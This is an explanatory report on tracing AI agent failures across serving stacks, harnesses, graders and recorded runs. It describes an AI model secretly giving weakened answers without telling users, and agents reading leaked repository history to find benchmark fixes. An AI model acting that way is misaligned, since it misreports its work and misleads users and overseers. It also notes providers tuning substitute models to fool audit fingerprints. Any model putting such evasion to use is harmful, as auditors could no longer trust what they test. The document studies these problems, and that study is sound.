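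Quantization, a watermark or a badly implemented sampling setting can change a model's output distribution, so a difference in distribution doesn't prove that a provider substituted another model. Some services' outputs differed more from those of the published weights than an entirely different model's outputs would have.

The problem is more serious among resellers of closed models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell indirect access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models on each of three services, 24 combinations, by asking selected questions and finding the known model whose answers were closest. Eleven of the 24 matched the wrong model. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most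 closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

To measure the method's error rates, the researchers set up honest and dishonest services. The fingerprint wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time, while Gao and colleagues' test missed nearly 19% of the substitutions. If all 24 combinations had been honest, the fingerprint would have been expected to flag fewer than one, so chance can't explain the eleven it flagged.

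The largest loss of quality was in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly on Google's own service and about 37% on all three shadow APIs. The fingerprint test still identified the model correctly on all three, although one was unusually far from the official version. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem. The three services scored nearly the same, so they may have shared a supplier or a setting, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

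Ordinary benchmarks can also miss a real substitution. The model that one service offered as GPT-4o mini appeared to be the open model Qwen2.5-7B. On a test of advanced science, the two models score almost the same, with 42.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 44.6% for GPT-4o mini. They differ much more on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3% and GPT-4o mini scores 14.4%.

*KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limit of what a model knows. The auditor compares the reseller's answers with those of the official service, and a mistake that the official model makes consistently is as useful as a correct answer. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its experiments, which covered 16 services, and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. But with only 16 comparisons, a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

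A dishonest provider could replace only some of the answers. This is harder to detect, partly because honest providers also use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default prompts, so a very sensitive test would wrongly flag many of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it. A different temperature shifts the scores of the whole batch, so the method first finds the temperature that fits the batch best. It then counts the answers that are still far too surprising and compares that count with the real model's counts under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

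When a cheaper model answered about 20 of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that made no substitutions. The researchers calibrated an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test in the same way, but it never detected substitution at this rate in the main comparisons.

API-TAIL's ability to detect Qwen3.6-27B, an older model, standing in for Qwen3.8-27B depended on the serving stack that ran the older model. On ordinary user requests, the method never detected 10% substitution when the older model ran on the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. When another company served the same older model, the method detected the substitution 69% of the time with 200 requests. The researchers also found that the developer's service applies a penalty on repeated words.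 If they had left such penalties out of the legitimate configurations, their test would have wrongly flagged the developer's genuine model as a substitute.

A provider that expects an audit can try to defeat it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research that fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that prompts or later editing can hide the differences between related models, and proposes testing the summaries of a model's reasoning instead of its answers.

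API-TAIL needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models such as Claude. KBF needs only the official service, which it uses as the reference for comparison. Neither method can show whether a closed model's developer has changed what the official service delivers.

### Rerouting by the developer

The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable models openly switch some requests to another model. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Comparing the two gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a safeguard intervened and the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished the task. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself, so the switch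 lowered the score only slightly on this test, and chance may account for part of the 3.7-point gap between Mythos and Fable.

A published score for Fable 5 may include another model's answers, because blocked requests can be passed to a fallback model. Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute, lets users name these fallback models. With fallback off, blocked requests may count as failures, so evaluators need to report which setting they used.

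According to Anthropic, the Fable models now pass offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Flagged requests in biology or the development of frontier AI models go to Opus 5. No model answers requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch until the user changes back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation.

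For developers who have set up fallback in the API, the response names the model that answered, marks the point where one model took over from another, and lists every attempt. According to Anthropic, for about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends later requests in it directly to the substitute. No model refuses those requests, so their responses have no marker. To find out why the tenth answer in a session was weak, an investigator would have to check that answer's model name and list of attempts, because the refusal may have happened on the fourth turn.

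### The hidden limits on Fable 5

The safeguard that Anthropic hid in June 2026 would have left none of this evidence. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which names three possible methods: rewriting the prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs), or applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. Fable 5 would still write the answer, so the customer would receive an apparently normal response from the right model.

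Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers, while other customers would hardly ever have received them. An auditor who sent 1,000 requests typical of all traffic would have had only a 26% chance of including an affected request. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on the restricted subjects alone would have been a more promising test, since a stronger model that did worse only on those subjects would look suspicious.

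The argument for secrecy was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be broader and blocks more harmless work. Fable 5's visible biology safeguard did affect harmless requests, sending the question "What is protein?" to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic also argued that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but that the terms alone would restrain only those willing to obey them. A weakened answer might slow a rival that would ignore the terms.

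In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the blogger mkotlikov argued that users can't tell when they have been given a weakened answer by mistake, whereas they can see a mistaken refusal and use another tool. Such mistakes were likely, because small models and frontier models are trained with code that uses the same methods. A researcher whose training program ran badly might have spent days looking for a bug in their own work.

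In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that a model that secretly becomes less capable is itself misaligned. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology and cybersecurity. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate but called hiding it a serious mistake. Others also opposed the restriction itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, told his followers that Anthropic should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it.

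In the statement Willison reproduced, Anthropic called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why. The revised system card describes the visible safeguard that replaced the hidden one. It also discloses that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, though Anthropic had found no increase in apparent distress in the version it released.

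The critics were right about the secrecy, because its effects reached far beyond the 0.03% of traffic. Once Anthropic announced that it would weaken some answers without telling users, nobody working on machine learning could rule out the safeguard as the cause of a bad answer. Because the safeguard's existence was public, a determined rival also knew to compare Fable 5 with other models, while an ordinary researcher had less time and reason to do so.

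Anthropic now also discourages probing by charging for requests that the biology, frontier-development and reasoning-extraction classifiers block, even when those requests produce no output. Repeated attempts to get past the classifiers therefore cost money. Researchers blocked by mistake pay too, but they receive the reason for the refusal and can take the work to another model.

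## Experiments that change one layer and hold the others fixed

Comparing providers isolates the serving stack. An investigator can test other layers the same way, by replacing one layer, keeping the tasks and everything else fixed, and comparing the results. Software engineers call this kind of comparison differential testing. They give two versions of a program the same input and investigate any difference in the output. Since a model's answers also vary by chance, the investigator has to compare success rates rather than single outputs.

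### Repairing a pipeline by hand

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to a three-part system that wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector listed the objects and activities in the image from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A language model, which had no access to the image, turned the list into 500 likely sentences. A reranker then chose the sentence that best fitted the image.

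The researchers wanted to know which part was most worth improving. Building a better version of each would have taken a lot of engineering, so they paid people online to correct each part's output by hand. The workers edited the detector's word lists, deleted sentences that were clumsy or made no sense, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers then fed the corrections back into the system and asked workers to judge the new captions. All the repairs for 1,000 images cost $1,850.

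| Part repaired | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Often the top ten captions included a good one, but the reranker had chosen a worse one. For about a fifth of the images, none of the ten was good, so even a perfect reranker would have failed.

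Improving one part sometimes made the caption worse. In one example, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers corrected the list, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Across all the images, correcting the detector's objects raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, but correcting its activities lowered it to 57.1%. That drop is only seven images in 1,000 and may be due to chance, but the activity corrections clearly did not help. Even with the right words, the language model sometimes produced phrases that made no sense, such as "A woman holding an office".

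The counterfactual test of cause misses a fault like this one when an investigator repairs one part at a time. The detector's activity lists contained errors, but the language model could not use the corrections well.

The method works only on parts whose output people can read and correct. In a coding agent, a person could rewrite a summary of the history or a malformed tool call, but nobody can correct a model's weights by hand. Most experiments on agents therefore swap whole models and harnesses.

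### Crossing models with harnesses

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues combined four harnesses (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents) with four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). They used six benchmarks but ran DeepSeek on only four, because the other two include images. Each pair attempted each of its tasks four times. Including some additional systems and conditions, the study produced 52,168 runs.

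All the pairs had the same tasks, permissions and resource limits, but each harness kept its own prompts, tools and way of managing context. So the experiment can show that changing the harness mattered, but not which part was responsible.

A run counts as a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves something the benchmark can grade, such as a patch that applies to the code. The answer may still be wrong. The valid completion rate (VCR) is the share of all scheduled runs that meet this standard:

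VCR = (1 / (T × R)) × Σ U(i, r)

Here T is the number of tasks, R is the number of repetitions, and U(i, r) is 1 if repetition r of task i was a valid completion and 0 otherwise.

Some models and harnesses work together better or worse than their separate averages suggest. The interaction residual measures this:

residual(m, h) = v(m, h) − v(m, ·) − v(·, h) + v(·, ·)

In this formula, v(m, h) is the rate for model m with harness h, v(m, ·) is the model's average over all harnesses, v(·, h) is the harness's average over all models, and v(·, ·) is the overall average. A residual of zero means the pair performed as the averages predict.

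### Why neither layer is simply bad

Zhang and colleagues calculate the residual for valid completion rates, but the same arithmetic works for task scores. The scores below come from SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 programming problems that would each take an experienced developer at least an hour. Each pair made 180 attempts.

| Problems solved | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.11% | 32.22% | 34.17% |
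| MiniMax M3 | 30.56% | 62.78% | 46.67% |
| Average | 33.33% | 47.50% | 40.42% |

For MiniMax with OpenCode, the residual is

62.78 − 46.67 − 47.50 + 40.42 = 9.03

The averages predict a score of 53.75%, and the pair scored about nine points higher. In a two-by-two table, all four residuals have the same size, so DeepSeek with Codex CLI is also about nine points above its prediction, and the other two pairs are about nine points below theirs.

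The bottom row alone is too little evidence to call Codex CLI a bad harness. DeepSeek did no worse with it than with OpenCode, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested only with Codex CLI, solved 65.56% of the problems, more than any of the 16 crossed pairs. The right-hand column alone is also too little evidence to call DeepSeek a bad model, because with Codex CLI it scored slightly higher than MiniMax.

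The best repair, and therefore the layer to blame, depends on which model and harness a firm already uses. A firm that uses MiniMax with Codex CLI would gain 32 points by changing the harness but only about six by switching to DeepSeek. A firm that uses DeepSeek with OpenCode would gain about 31 points by switching to MiniMax but only four by changing the harness.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. If the attempts are independent, the difference between two harnesses for one model has a standard error of about five points. DeepSeek's four-point advantage with Codex CLI is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, while MiniMax's 32-point advantage with OpenCode is strong evidence. The two effects differ by 36 points, with a standard error of about seven, so the interaction between model and harness is well supported.

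Invalid completions explain part of why MiniMax solved fewer problems with Codex CLI than with OpenCode. Its valid completion rate was 70.6% with Codex CLI and 95.0% with OpenCode. But even among valid completions, MiniMax solved about 43% of the problems with Codex CLI and at least 61% with OpenCode, so preventing every invalid completion would probably not have closed the gap.

A residual also depends on which other models and harnesses are in the table. For valid completion on these problems, Zhang and colleagues give MiniMax with OpenCode a residual of +7.1 when they include all four models and +3.3 when they leave out DeepSeek. The type of task matters even more. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over a very long context, MiniMax solved 87% of the tasks with Codex CLI and 21% with OpenCode, the reverse of the pattern on the programming problems. A company that chose MiniMax's harness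 by its programming score would therefore have chosen poorly for this kind of work. On LOCA-Bench, the harness accounted for 67% of the variation among the pairs' average scores, the model for 9%, and the interaction for 23%.

### Perfect completion with a score of 12

Kimi K2.7 had very high completion rates but very low scores on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spanning several simulated days. The grader checks the final state of the simulated office services and gives partial credit, up to 100.

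| Kimi K2.7 with | Valid completion rate | Score | Runs with a missing action | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100.00% | 11.96 | 6.75% | 173,000 |
| Pi CLI | 99.25% | 11.93 | 40.50% | 56,000 |
| OpenCode | 88.00% | 70.36 | 0% | 3,217,000 |
| DeepAgents | 53.25% | 58.65 | 0% | 9,745,000 |

A dashboard that tracked only completed runs would rank the two worst harnesses highest. DeepAgents ended almost half its runs abnormally, often after Kimi had done much of the work.

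Zhang and colleagues looked for missing actions, cases where the model's reasoning included a planned action but its response contained no action or visible text. They found these only with Codex CLI and Pi CLI, the two harnesses with low scores, so missing actions seemed to be a good explanation for those scores.

The scores of individual runs rule out missing actions as the cause of the 58-point gap between Codex CLI and OpenCode. With each of these harnesses, runs with a missing action scored less than 1.3 points below runs without one. If the affected runs had done as well as the others, the average would have risen by less than 0.1 points with Codex CLI and by about half a point with Pi CLI. Pi CLI also had six times as many affected runs as Codex CLI but almost the same score.

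Kimi used about one nineteenth as many tokens with Codex CLI as with OpenCode, so it probably stopped after doing very little, and the harness treated this as a normal ending. The model may have stopped issuing action requests, or it may have issued requests that the harness failed to recognise and treated as a final answer. The audit would also have missed any response in which the model described its next action in visible text and then stopped. Reading Kimi's raw output from just before each run ended would help distinguish these possibilities.

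Codex CLI can handle these tasks, since MiniMax scored 58 with it and Qwen scored 61. Kimi can handle them too, as its score with OpenCode shows. The failure therefore comes from combining Kimi with Codex CLI, but the swap doesn't reveal the mechanism.

### When the test is the faulty layer

These comparisons also depend on the software that sets up the tasks, runs the agent and scores the result. Anthropic calls the infrastructure that runs the whole evaluation an evaluation harness, which is distinct from the agent's own harness, and calls the logic that scores the agent's work a grader. Faults in the evaluation harness or the grader can look like faults in the model.

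CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. The team that runs its leaderboard first reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5, using the team's standard harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code. The team checked his results and published them in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

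| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 seemed worse than the older Opus 4.1 when both ran with CORE-Agent, but it was 36 points better with Claude Code. A developer who upgraded the model and kept CORE-Agent as the harness could have concluded that Anthropic had released a weaker model.

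The team was unsure why the harness made so much difference. It suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered a stronger one. Rerunning Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent with only those instructions removed would test the second idea.

Grading errors had also lowered the model's score. The benchmark's designers had run each task three times and accepted answers within a range based on the variation among those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team marked the model's answers to eight such tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The score rose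 from 78% to 95%. These errors had attracted little attention when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to encounter them.

The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists both scores for Opus 4.5 and shows that each of these results comes from a single run. Its percentages imply 45 tasks, so CORE-Agent's nine-point advantage with Opus 4.1 is only four tasks and could easily be chance. The gap for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is much harder to explain by chance.

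A model does not always perform better in its own company's harness. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on a different set of tasks and estimated the length of task each model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. Neither Claude Code nor Codex appeared to beat METR's default harnesses. Opus 4.5 was also in the CORE-Bench comparison, so the large effect there probably depended on CORE-Agent or the tasks as well as the model.

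### Time, memory and leaked answers

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though people and AI models had reviewed the tasks before release. In more than half of the 28, the grader didn't match the instructions. One grader, for example, required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, which the instructions never mentioned. Some tasks had stopped working when outside software or websites changed, and others allowed too little time, memory or disk space.

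The researchers repaired the tasks and tested 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points and agents moved by up to three places, although the overall ranking stayed similar. In five tasks, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mostly because the grader accepted valid solutions that it had previously rejected.

The benchmark's time limits also distorted comparisons of harnesses. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic harness. With limits up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five. Terminus-2 had mainly slowed the models down, so they ran out of time on tasks they could have finished. The standard score is still useful to someone with a deadline, but it does not show that the models were less capable in Terminus-2.

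According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) showed that infrastructure configuration alone can change coding scores. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues removed the memory limits and the agent's time limits from Terminal-Bench 2, and most models gained five to ten points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 73.9% to 83.1% in the same harness. Most of the gains came from a few tasks that had repeatedly run out of time. Slow responses from a model's server, failed requests and downloads over a crowded network all use up time the agent needs for the task.

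The test environment can also make a model look better than it is. In SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, the agent receives a copy of a project from before somebody fixed a bug. Gupta and colleagues found that the public copies still contained later versions of the code, so an agent that looked through the project's history could find the fix. When they removed the later versions and changed nothing else, Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6%. GPT-5.4 lost about three points, and some models lost nothing because they rarely looked at the history. Separately, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

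### The order of checks

These cases suggest checking the grader first, then the environment, then the harness and finally the model. Jarmak supports this order by describing evaluation as a chain in which a weakness in the tasks, the environment or the checking of results can invalidate later conclusions. In Terminal-Bench, for example, a developer who compared harnesses before checking the time limits would have mistaken a slow harness for one that made the model less capable.

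| Layer | Experiment | Evidence of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Submit the reference solution, other correct solutions and some wrong ones | It rejects correct work or accepts wrong work |
| Environment | Change the time and memory limits; remove anything that reveals the answer | The score changes with the same model and harness |
| Harness | Run the same model in another harness on the same tasks | The model does much better in one of them |
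| Model | Run another model in at least two harnesses | The original model does worse in all of them |

Running the reference solution is an easy way to test the grader and the environment together. If it fails, one of them has a fault. If it passes, the grader may still reject correct solutions that differ from the reference, as CORE-Bench's grader did, so someone also needs to read a sample of the failed answers. AI models can help choose the sample, but Buchanan and colleagues found that cheaper models often disagreed about which tasks had broken because of outside changes. They relied on rerunning the reference solutions to find those tasks.

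Before comparing harnesses, the investigator also has to decide how to treat runs that failed because of the infrastructure. *SpecPath* (2026), a test of coding agents, excludes failures caused by the provider or the testing software and reports them separately, but counts a timeout or a missing patch against the agent. Gupta and colleagues count every failure, because removing runs can inflate the score.

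Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 succeed, 30 fail and 10 break because of infrastructure problems. Excluding the broken runs gives a score of 67%, and including them gives 60%. The higher figure is a better estimate of the agent's ability if runs break at random. But long runs have more time to break and often involve harder tasks, so excluding broken runs can make the benchmark easier. Reporting both figures avoids the choice. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI evaluated two models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. Each model's score on the full set could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points, depending on its results on the 23 missing problems.

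Each comparison also needs repeated runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two harnesses. The score for a single configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose the most probable token. A three-point gain after one run with a new harness may therefore be due to chance. Jarmak recommends running both harnesses on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, which reduces the uncertainty because differences in task difficulty cancel out.

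If a swap suggests that the harness caused a failure, smaller changes can identify the part responsible. Gupta and colleagues found that about 44% of Grok 4.2's attempts to write files in their harness failed. The tool could only create new files inside the project folder, but the model repeatedly tried to save temporary files elsewhere or overwrite existing ones. The researchers attributed the errors to a mismatch between how the model usually writes files and what the tool allows, not to poor reasoning. Changing only that tool would test their explanation more directly than replacing the whole harness.

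### From average effects to one incident

Swapping one layer shows what usually happens over many runs, but a customer whose project was ruined wants to know what happened in that particular run. For example, if MiniMax failed on a problem like those in SWE-bench-45 while running in Codex CLI, the customer might ask whether using OpenCode instead would have prevented the failure.

Of every 100 such runs, about 69 fail with Codex CLI and 37 fail with OpenCode, but the experiment does not show how much these two groups overlap. If all 37 would also have failed with Codex CLI, OpenCode would have prevented 32 of the 69 failures, or about 46%. If the groups overlap as little as possible, the 37 include all 31 runs that succeed with Codex CLI, so only about six would have failed with both harnesses. OpenCode would then have prevented 63 of the 69 failures, or about 90%. The probability that the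 harness made the difference for this customer is therefore between about 46% and 90%. More runs of the same experiment would make these two limits more precise but would not bring them closer together.

Even this range holds only if the customer's problem resembles the benchmark. MiniMax's advantage with OpenCode reversed on LOCA-Bench, so a customer with a different kind of task could get the opposite result. The harness, the model's serving stack or the outside services may also have changed since the incident, in which case a new experiment would test a different system.

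Trying the failed task again with OpenCode would not show what caused the failure either. MiniMax with OpenCode solved 82% of the SWE-bench-45 problems at least once in four attempts, but succeeded in only 63% of individual attempts. It often failed and succeeded on the same problem with no change to any layer. To learn more about the customer's case, an investigator needs the record of the failed run, so that they can rerun it from the same point with only one thing changed.

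## Locating the failing step in a recorded agent run

The log of a failed run often records several mistakes, and not all of them matter. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) counted 295 errors in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of five agents for web and file tasks. The agents recovered from some of these errors, and others only repeated an earlier mistake. In most research on failure attribution, a model reads such a log and tries to find the error that decided the outcome.

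### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues published in 2025, gave the task its usual form. The input is the log of a failed run by several cooperating agents, and the answer is the responsible agent and the decisive step. A step is decisive if it contains an error and correcting that error would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts:

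decisive step = the smallest t for which f(run with step t corrected) = the expected result

Here f gives the final result when everything before step t stays the same and the agents respond afresh to the correction. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to sets of steps, for runs in which no single correction is enough.

The definition is counterfactual, but the labels came from people who read the logs and chose one step for each failure without running the corrected versions. Different readers can choose different steps. Barke and colleagues took 44 Magentic-One runs from Who&When and relabelled them, marking the first error from which the agents never recovered. Their step matched the original label in only 16 runs. In one of the others, the original label marked an error that the coordinating agent later got around by handing the work to a different agent. The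 unrecoverable error came later, when an agent made up a file path.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. It cites MAST, an earlier study of 150 traces, which found that failures to verify work were common even in successful runs.

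In the first results on Who&When, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. It found the exact step in only 25.4% of the 126 runs by automatically generated teams of agents, and in 8.6% of the 58 runs by hand-designed teams, whose logs are longer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared such scores with rules that ignore what the log contains. Always naming the first step is right for 15.9% of the automatically generated teams' runs. The best such rule for the hand-designed teams is right for about 12% of runs, more than the original methods achieved. Six of the ten published results in the comparison were clearly better than these rules, but the original results were not.

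### Replaying a short run

Counterfactual replay means rerunning a recorded case with one thing changed to see whether the failure goes away. For example, a user might ask a team of agents to book the cheapest hotel in Leeds with free cancellation for 12 March.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the searcher for the cheapest hotel with free cancellation |
| 2 | Searcher | Calls a search tool, which returns the Abbey (£70, no refunds), the Bridge (£82, free cancellation) and the Crown (£95, free cancellation) |
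| 3 | Searcher | Reports that the Abbey is the cheapest and allows free cancellation |
| 4 | Planner | Tells the booker to reserve the Abbey |
| 5 | Booker | Reserves the Abbey |

An automatic check finds that the user can't cancel the booking, so the run fails.

To test step 3, an investigator restores the state just before it, replaces the searcher's report with "the Bridge, £82", and lets the planner and booker continue. The booker reserves the Bridge and the run passes. Correcting step 4 or step 5 would also have worked, because the planner or the booker could have chosen the Bridge. Step 3 is the earliest of the three, so it is the decisive step and the searcher is the responsible agent. Steps 1 and 2 contain no error. If any improvement counted as a correction, step 1 would qualify too, since the planner could have asked the searcher to quote each hotel's cancellation terms.

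*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by replaying the run with the proposed change and checking whether it succeeds. A diagnosis of step 5 would therefore earn credit here, even though the error entered at step 3. This measure suits someone who wants a repair, but it doesn't identify the earliest cause.

Chance can also make a harmless step look decisive. Suppose the searcher misreads such lists half the time. If the investigator rewords step 1 without improving it and reruns the rest, the searcher gets a second try at step 3 and succeeds in half of the replays. When the investigator is looking for the earliest decisive step, this problem gets worse as runs get longer. Suppose the real error is at step 10, and the run succeeds 10% of the time after a pointless change to any earlier step. An investigator who tests the steps in order, once each, has a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of blaming one of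 the nine earlier steps.

The remedy is to repeat the replays and include a control. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the model regenerate one step many times and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. ReplayRCA compares each replay that changes an action with one that restores the original action, a control that *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes as a placebo. If the hotel run passes in 18 of 20 replays with step 3 corrected and in 2 of 20 with the original report restored, that is good evidence that step 3 mattered.

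The outside world may also have changed since the run. The booker reserved the Abbey, so a careless replay could reserve a second room. If the Bridge has since filled up, the corrected run will fail, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that step 3 was not at fault. Replaying the tools' stored responses avoids part of the problem, but the log has no response to a request that the original run never made, such as reserving the Bridge. The investigator needs a simulated booking system that can return to its earlier state, including details that never appeared in the log, such as the number of rooms left. Few deployed agents work with services that allow this.

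### Labels from planted faults

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by starting with a run that succeeded. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inject one error there and let the agents continue. In the hotel case, they would start from a run that booked the Bridge, replay steps 1 and 2, and plant the misreading at step 3. They keep a case only if the result changes from success to failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses their data. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, covering text, images and video. Each is labelled with the agent, the step and the kind of error.

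*AgenTracer* (2025), later published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, had already combined both approaches. For failed runs, an analyser agent proposes corrections, and replays show which one makes the run succeed. For successful runs, a program inserts faults. This produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, which the researchers used to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to find decisive steps. The *AgenTracer* abstract reports that the model beat large commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

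Liu and colleagues object that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the steps before the planted fault may drift from the original. If the searcher also sent a different query at step 2, nobody could be sure that the fault at step 3 caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports this objection but notes that Liu and colleagues give no measurement of how often drift occurs. It also criticises replay methods in general for not measuring how faithful their replays are.

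Even if researchers replay the early steps exactly, they may wrongly label a planted fault as the cause of a failure, because the agents might have failed without it. Suppose they plant 1,000 faults, half always fatal and half harmless, in runs that would fail 20% of the time anyway. They would keep the 600 runs that fail, but 100 of those would contain a harmless fault, so one label in six would be wrong. Replaying the same runs without the faults would show how large this error is.

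Selecting the runs that fail is still better than assuming every planted fault causes a failure. *VERSE* (2026), which presents a system for improving agent harnesses, planted 3,868 faults in runs that had solved their tasks. Only 1,382 of these faults, about 36%, made the run fail. A reader who blamed the first visible mistake would therefore often blame a step that didn't affect the outcome.

Planted faults can also be too easy to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested predictors that received only limited clues, such as a step's position or its text, and could not check one step against another. On Who&When Pro, these predictors matched or beat GPT-4.1. A high score on this benchmark may therefore come from spotting text that looks planted, which would not help with a natural failure.

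### What AgentRx gains, and over what

Barke and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, designed AgentRx to give the model that reads the log more evidence. AgentRx first derives constraints from the tools' schemas (the definitions of their inputs and outputs), from any written policy for the job, and from the run itself. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion to check. In one example, an agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx creates a constraint that this figure must match the number of options in the tool's response. Code checks constraints of this kind, and a model checks those that need judgement, such as whether the agent had the user's consent. A judge model then receives the log and a list of violations with evidence, and identifies the first unrecoverable error and its category.

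The researchers tested AgentRx on 115 failed runs that they had labelled by hand, which took 20 to 24 minutes per run. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports gains of 23.6% in locating the failing step and 22.9% in naming the cause "over prompting baselines". The baseline for these gains is the researchers' own GPT-5 judge, which has the failure categories and follows the human annotators' procedure but has no constraints. The step had to match the annotators' step exactly, and the cause had to match their choice from nine categories.

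| Failed runs | Right step: baseline → AgentRx | Right cause: baseline → AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, customer service for a shop (29) | 32.2% → 54.0% | 25.3% → 40.2% |
| Flash, faults in cloud services (42) | 80.9% → 83.3% | 53.9% → 60.3% |
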